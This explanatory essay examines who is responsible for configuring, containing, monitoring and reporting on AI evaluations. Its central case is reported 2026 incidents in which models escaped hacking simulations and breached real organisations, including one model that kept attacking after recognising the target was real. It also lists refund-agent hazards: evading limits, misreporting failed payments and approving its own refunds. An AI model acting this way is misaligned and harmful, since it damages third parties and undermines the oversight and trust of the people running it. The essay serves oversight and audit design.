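The FDA's drug centre gives each decision to one person but makes it hard to ignore a specialist quietly. Under the FDA's *Equal Voice* (2025), the centre must name a decision-maker for each regulatory decision, and everyone involved should know who that is and what question needs answering. Despite the policy's name, the decision-maker may give more weight to the disciplines most relevant to the question.

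The FDA aims for "alignment", which it distinguishes from agreement. Someone is aligned if they support a decision because the decision-maker considered all the views, even though they would have chosen differently. This lets a team act without pretending to be unanimous. The risk is that a manager could report that the team was aligned when several members still thought the decision was wrong.

The paperwork reduces that risk. Staff enter their views and evidence in the official file whether or not there is a dispute. A decision-maker who disagrees with a discipline's view must explain why early enough for its specialists to take the matter higher. The final memorandum records the main issues, the reasoning and how the decision-maker handled disagreements.

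A specialist who still objects can write a formal dispute statement. It must be signed and dated, and nobody may change or remove it once it is in the file. It can't include new information, which the FDA defines to include new analyses of old data. The specialist has to take any new information back to the original decision-maker first. This rule prevents people from saving their best argument for the appeal, but it could also delay someone who discovers a serious error late.

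There are three formal routes:

| Route | When staff use it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A | The dispute is within one chain of management | The manager one level above the decision-maker |
| B | The dispute is between disciplines | The manager one level above, after consulting managers of equal rank in the other disciplines |
| C | The matter is urgent and could seriously harm public health | The centre's director, with advice from a special panel |

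On the first two routes, the specialist can appeal further to the director and then to the FDA commissioner's office. The manager who decides an appeal should also be the one who signs the decision on the drug. A senior manager who overrules someone therefore can't leave a subordinate to take responsibility for the result.

On route C, the panel includes a member from a list proposed by the specialist and, as far as possible, excludes anyone who has already decided the matter. If its members can't agree, their report must include the different opinions. The deadlines add up to about 50 working days: 5 to accept the case, 5 to appoint the panel, up to 35 for its review and 5 for the director's decision. The director can shorten the panel's review, but an AI developer that gives outside testers only a few days with a new model would still need a much faster process.

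The policy also forbids retaliation and warns managers that staff may be reluctant to contradict them. But every route within the centre ends with its director, who helps decide whether a case is serious enough for route C. If the director is the source of the pressure, the commissioner's office may be a specialist's best option. *Equal Voice* contains no figures on how many disputes staff have raised or won, so it is hard to tell how well the protections work.

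In nuclear regulation, Murley's 1987 letter required any branch proposing a change to the NRC's manual to send the director of reactor regulation a discussion of any unresolved comments. When the proposal went to a review committee, it had to include the relevant divisions' agreement or "divergent views", so the committee could see any disagreement among specialists before it gave its opinion.

Murley's letter also covered reviewers who thought the manual was too weak. They needed management approval to go beyond a section's scope or criteria. If they believed that public safety required stricter treatment of one plant, they had to report this promptly to management. If the problem affected a whole class of plants, they had to use a separate procedure for general issues. These rules protect companies from a reviewer's personal preferences and can turn one person's concern into a requirement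 for everyone. But they also create extra work for a reviewer who notices something outside the assigned topic, and a busy reviewer may leave it for someone else.

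## Who is responsible for what in AI evaluations, and how could the gaps be closed?

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations during several safety tests. The tests were hacking exercises that Irregular, one of the outside testers of GPT-6 Astra, was running for AI developers. The exercises were supposed to stay inside a simulation, but the models got out through test machines that could reach the internet.

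In each exercise, the model had to find a hidden piece of information by attacking a fictional company. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three of its Claude models had each broken into a different organisation. In the most serious case, Claude reached a real company's database. Several facts combined to make this possible:

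- The test machine was online.
- The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access.
- The fictional company had the same name as a real website.
- The model was running without the filters and monitoring that protect Anthropic's public products, because the exercise measured what it could do.
- The model, Claude Opus 4.7, kept attacking after it recognised that the company was real.

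This was an interaction hazard, because testing without filters and using a made-up company name are each normal on their own. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks, and that Claude might have behaved differently if it had been told in its instructions that it was online.

The developers disclosed the incidents at different times and disagreed about fault. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes from CNN. OpenAI used similar words, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Google described its model's behaviour as appropriate (A News, *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test*, 2026).

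| Developer | Public disclosure | Its account of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July, after its own review | A "misunderstanding" with Irregular, with missed checks on both sides |
| Meta | 5 August | Irregular's misconfiguration |
| OpenAI | By 7 August | Irregular's misconfiguration |
| Google | 18 September, after a newspaper asked | Internet access left on by accident; the model "acted appropriately" |

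### Who was supposed to configure, contain, watch and report?

Irregular built the exercises and named the fictional companies. It explained in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it normally checks whether a name is taken, but had missed this little-known website. Anthropic says it told Claude in its instructions that there was no internet access. Nobody compared those instructions with the machine's settings.

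It is harder to tell who was responsible for containment. Irregular considers controlled internet access essential to some exercises, because real attackers use the internet. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that Irregular and the developers weren't fully aligned on procedures and safeguards for these tests.

Anthropic calls the problem both a misunderstanding and a misconfiguration. If someone chose the wrong setting, checking it would help, but if each side had a different idea of the right setting, they needed to agree on it in writing first. The public statements don't show which explanation matters more.

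Neither company noticed the break-ins as they happened. Anthropic concedes that both could have reviewed the records more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have revealed the problem sooner. Irregular replies that such monitoring is difficult because the records of a hacking exercise are full of attacks that are supposed to be there. It adds that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It also typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests.

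Anthropic's figures support Irregular on this point. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. By contrast, trying to open a public website from the test machine would have taken a minute.

Reporting depended on a chain of voluntary decisions. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic found its incidents within two days and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers by the end of the month, so Google learned in late July about break-ins that happened in May. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

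Google told the federal authorities and the three companies its model had entered, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*. It saw no need to tell the public because the model had stopped each time and done no harm. It compared the episode to a bug bounty programme, in which companies reward people for reporting security flaws. The comparison is weak because companies that run such programmes invite people to look for flaws, and these three had not invited Google.

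In August, The Record asked Irregular whether other clients had the same problem, and Irregular declined to answer. It later explained that it had timed its account to let its customers disclose first. A contractor has good reason to do this, but it left nobody responsible for telling the public how many incidents there had been. The Record pointed out that even Irregular's published findings did not give a total. Irregular and the developers also did not say whether any victims were considering legal action.

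Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, asked Meta who may approve running a model with reduced safeguards, whether its staff had watched the tests in real time, and how it notifies victims. A governance reviewer would ask the same questions, and the answers would have been more useful before the first exercise.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It promised more monitoring and stricter checks on its suppliers, and said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Irregular disabled the exercise and plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers. It also wants to recheck company names before every run, because people register new websites all the time. OpenAI published a framework for reporting incidents in September.

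Agreeing on the settings would not prevent every such accident. The Record reports that Claude Mythos 5 sent phishing emails to real developers and planted malicious code in a real software project during a separate evaluation by AISI. AISI had allowed internet access in that test. Somebody still has to decide whether a setting is acceptable, and stop the test if it turns out not to be.

### Would more supervisors have helped?

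In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) proposes that several supervisors, human or AI, assess an agent's risky actions during a test. One might check whether an action is within the agent's permissions, while another considers its effects on other systems. But Lu warns that the supervisors may rely on the same incorrect information or overlook the same risks, so their agreement alone doesn't establish safety. For example, more supervisors would have added little if they had all believed the machines were offline.

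In the Claude exercises, the incorrect information was that the model had no internet access. A supervisor who believed this would have thought Claude was attacking a simulated company, as the task required. A second supervisor using a different AI model could easily have made the same mistake.

Lu therefore adds an independent verifier, who checks whether a particular control works. The verifier doesn't have to understand the agent's plan, because confirming that a machine can't reach the internet is much easier than predicting everything an agent might do with a connection. Lu wants verifiers to repeat the check whenever the relevant settings change. A successful check confirms only the conditions the verifier tested, so someone still has to choose the right conditions to test.

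Lu also wants the outer boundary of the test environment to stay in place when testers relax the safeguards inside it. If an agent could affect real systems, the test must stop without waiting for the supervisors to agree. That requires a person or an automatic control with the authority to stop the test alone, but a developer and an evaluator could each assume that the other has that authority. Lu reports no trial of this design, so it is hard to know how many incidents it would prevent.

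### Contracts, standards and laws

For now, contracts between developers and evaluators assign most duties. Early arrangements gave evaluators few duties. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR first worked on GPT-4 and Claude under a non-disclosure agreement. METR had no right or responsibility to publish its findings, and nobody formally expected them to affect a release. METR asked people not to describe this work as an audit.

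Other industries separate the roles more clearly. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* recommends ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance outside traditional financial audits. The standard distinguishes the party responsible for the subject being assessed, the party that measures it, the party that commissions the work, the practitioner who gives assurance, and the people who will rely on the result. BABL AI sells audits, so it benefits if developers adopt such standards.

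In the hacking exercises, the developers were responsible for their models and commissioned the tests, and Irregular did the measuring. Nobody seems to have given separate assurance that the test environment was safe. A contract based on these five roles would have made it clear that nobody had this role, but the parties would still have had to find someone to take it on.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) tries to standardise how evaluators report their results. It asks them to state whether they are estimating what a model can do, testing its safeguards or comparing it with other models. It also asks them to describe the exact system tested, the tools and time it had, and how they looked for cheating or deliberate underperformance. These details can change a result considerably. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a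 person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about six hours after METR excluded successes that came from cheating.

The playbook covers one kind of interaction, because it treats the software around a model as part of what the evaluator tests. It leaves open how to evaluate misalignment and a model's tendencies, and it doesn't cover how the company uses the results. Its glossary distinguishes an evaluation, a particular test, from an assessment, a broader judgement based on several kinds of evidence. But its recommendations are about reporting evaluations, and they don't make anyone responsible for assessments.

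AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Five evaluators could each meet these conditions and still leave a gap between their tasks.

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to assigning responsibility for severe risks at all levels of the company, so the developer has to answer for those risks as a whole. The code also expects outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't clarify what this means in practice. An evaluator with too little access may be unable to study how a model's behaviour combines with the company's internal permissions.

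Two Californian bills from 2025 focused on reviewers. As first proposed, SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Under SB 813, a named certifier would at least have endorsed an overall conclusion. The AB 1405 register would identify the auditors, but not show whether anyone had compared their findings.

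### Evaluators inside the company

The most ambitious arrangements so far are voluntary. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, and that leaders of the main AI companies signed a White House accord committing them to independent external auditors.

Six METR employees now have office space, company computers and broad internal access at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

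| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third, used by METR | Roughly an employee's | Similar to the second level |

Evaluators at the second and third levels can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material. This is a large improvement on METR's early agreements. METR's access should also let it study how the company's models, staff and safeguards interact.

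Outside reviewers have divided Anthropic's August 2026 risk report by chapter. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. METR published a review of the misalignment chapter in October and one of the automated research chapter in November. A conclusion in one chapter can depend on evidence in another. For example, a biology chapter might treat a model as low-risk because only vetted customers can use it, while the evidence about how well the company vets them is elsewhere. A reviewer who reads only the biology chapter could find the argument sound without seeing that evidence.

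A reviewer of one section can still find serious problems. In May, METR judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. But reviewing one section doesn't establish whether a report's overall conclusion holds.

Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He contrasts them with the large teams of resident examiners at big banks. His point is strongest if METR has to cover the whole company, but six people could thoroughly investigate one well-chosen combination of hazards, provided they report what they left out.

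### A lead auditor for AI

Brundage and colleagues propose a lead auditor who would be responsible for the whole audit, including the work of subcontractors or consortium partners. The audit would cover the company's models, computing hardware and governance together, so interactions between them would be in scope.

Applied to a hacking exercise like Irregular's, the role could involve four steps:

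1. Before the test, the lead writes down who configures the machines, who contains the model, who watches it and who reports problems. The developer and the tester both sign.
2. The lead gives each party the facts it needs from the other. The tester learns that the instructions tell the model it is offline, and the developer learns which machines need internet access.
3. Someone who did not build the environment checks its boundary, and has the authority to stop the test.
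4. Afterwards, the lead compares the findings, asks which of them depend on each other, and reports anything that nobody examined.

The second step would probably have exposed the misunderstanding, because one party would have read that the model was offline and the other would have read that the machine was online. The fourth step matters for the result as well as for safety, because if a model got its answer from a real website, the score no longer measures its performance in the simulation.

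The lead needs at least as much access as the specialists. Suppose SecureBio finds something that matters only in combination with METR's findings. If SecureBio's contract doesn't let it share the evidence with METR or a lead, nobody outside the developer can make the connection. Apollo Research (2026) argues that without deeper access, outsiders may soon struggle to make or verify rigorous claims about loss of control. If only part of the audit team sees the most sensitive material, on the company's premises, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, that part would have to include the lead.

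Cost is a smaller obstacle for the largest developers. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Brundage and colleagues' rough minimum for a company-wide audit, $1 million, would be 0.5% of the $200 million that averages out to per year. But a small shop selling kettles couldn't justify even the $300,000 they estimate for auditing a single system.

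Few firms have the expertise to test AI models, so one firm's mistake can affect the whole industry. Irregular was testing models for at least four competing developers, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes it as a firm trusted by the top AI labs. This concentration had one advantage, which was that Irregular could notify all its affected customers once it knew about the problem. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with endorsements for particular specialities, which would help a lead find qualified people but wouldn't quickly increase their number.

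The lead also needs to be independent of the developer. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but companies have given it access and free use of their models, which they could presumably withdraw. Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, and suggest that the Frontier Model Forum start it. This would make an assessor less dependent on any one company, but developers as a group could still influence how the money is spent if the Forum controlled it.

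Brundage and colleagues would add disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. These rules would strengthen independence but exclude some of the few people with enough experience. A reasonable compromise is to apply the strictest rules to the lead and disclose the specialists' conflicts of interest.

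### A coverage map for the refund agent

The shop can apply the same ideas to its refund agent at much lower cost. In the table below, the person in the second column is responsible for showing that the check was done, keeping the evidence and reporting the result. Someone else may be responsible for fixing any problems found. A second reviewer examines only the most serious hazards, which could empty the shop's account or harm outsiders.

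| Hazard | Who answers | Second reviewer | Evidence | Repeat when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refund over $200 goes out without approval | Governance reviewer | Threat reviewer | Attempts to refund $201 on the live system | The limit or payment software changes |
| A false courier page redirects a refund | Threat reviewer | Behaviour reviewer | Success rate over repeated attacks | The model, its filters or the courier's website changes |
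| The agent splits refunds to avoid the limit | Behaviour reviewer | None | Test runs and a search of the payment log | The model or its instructions change |
| The agent reports a failed payment as successful | Behaviour reviewer | None | Emails compared with the payment log | The model or payment tool changes |
| The manager approves improper requests | Governance reviewer | None | Planted requests in a busy week | A new manager starts or the workload doubles |
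| *Interaction:* an automatic reply counts as approval | Lead assessor | Behaviour reviewer | A request sent while the manager's automatic reply is on | The model, email system or approval process changes |
| *Interaction:* the agent edits the staff directory and approves its own refunds | Lead assessor | Threat reviewer | An attempt on a test copy with the live permissions | Anyone changes the agent's permissions |
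| *Interaction:* the courier's agent adds the shop's compensation to its next bill | Lead assessor | None | Compensation compared with later bills | The courier changes its agent or prices |
| A test affects real customers or companies | Threat reviewer | Lead assessor | An attempt to reach an outside website from the test machine | Before every test |
| The model has a dangerous flaw that the shop can't detect | The model's developer | Governance reviewer | The system card for the exact version in use | The developer releases a new version |

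The lead assessor is responsible for the three interaction hazards because none of them belongs to a single specialist. To find more such hazards, the lead could draw a diagram of who controls what, as in STPA, and ask each specialist which of their conclusions depend on something they did not check. For example, if the behaviour reviewer assumed that a person reads the approval requests, the lead would add that assumption to the map as a new row unless the map already covered it.

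Each name in the table should be a person's, and that person should accept the duty in writing. This matters most in the last row, because the shop can't make the developer responsible by writing the developer's name there. If the developer doesn't accept the duty in its contract, the shop should write "nobody" in the cell, and the shop's owner should decide whether to use the model anyway.

The finished map also needs the date of each check, the version tested and a link to the evidence. A second reviewer should reach a conclusion before seeing the first reviewer's, and use a different method where possible.

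A small organisation may have to give several roles to one consultant. It could then save money by paying a different person to check only the six rows that have a second reviewer. Naming the same consultant as both reviewers would fill in the table without providing a separate check.

Anyone who notices something that isn't on the map should be able to send it to the lead, who must assign it to somebody or record why it needs no action.

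The last column is useful only if the people who make changes check it. A new version of the model would reopen five of the ten rows and a new manager would reopen one, so whoever approves a change should consult the map first. The change shouldn't go live until the lead has seen new results for the most serious hazards it affects. A real incident should also reopen its row and any row that relied on the same assumption.

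Brundage and colleagues recommend occasional deep reviews of a company's governance, reviews after major events, and continuous automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest. For the shop, this might mean reviewing the approval process once a year, repeating the tests in the map after each relevant change, and comparing payments with approvals every night.

Some changes will go unreported, especially those outside the shop, so each result should also expire after a fixed period. If an unreported change is equally likely to happen on any day and the shop repeats the check once a year, an outdated result will stay on the map for about six months on average. Repeating the check every three months would reduce this to about six weeks. The shop could run the $201 refund test that often, since it takes a few minutes, but probably not a full set of attacks with false courier pages.
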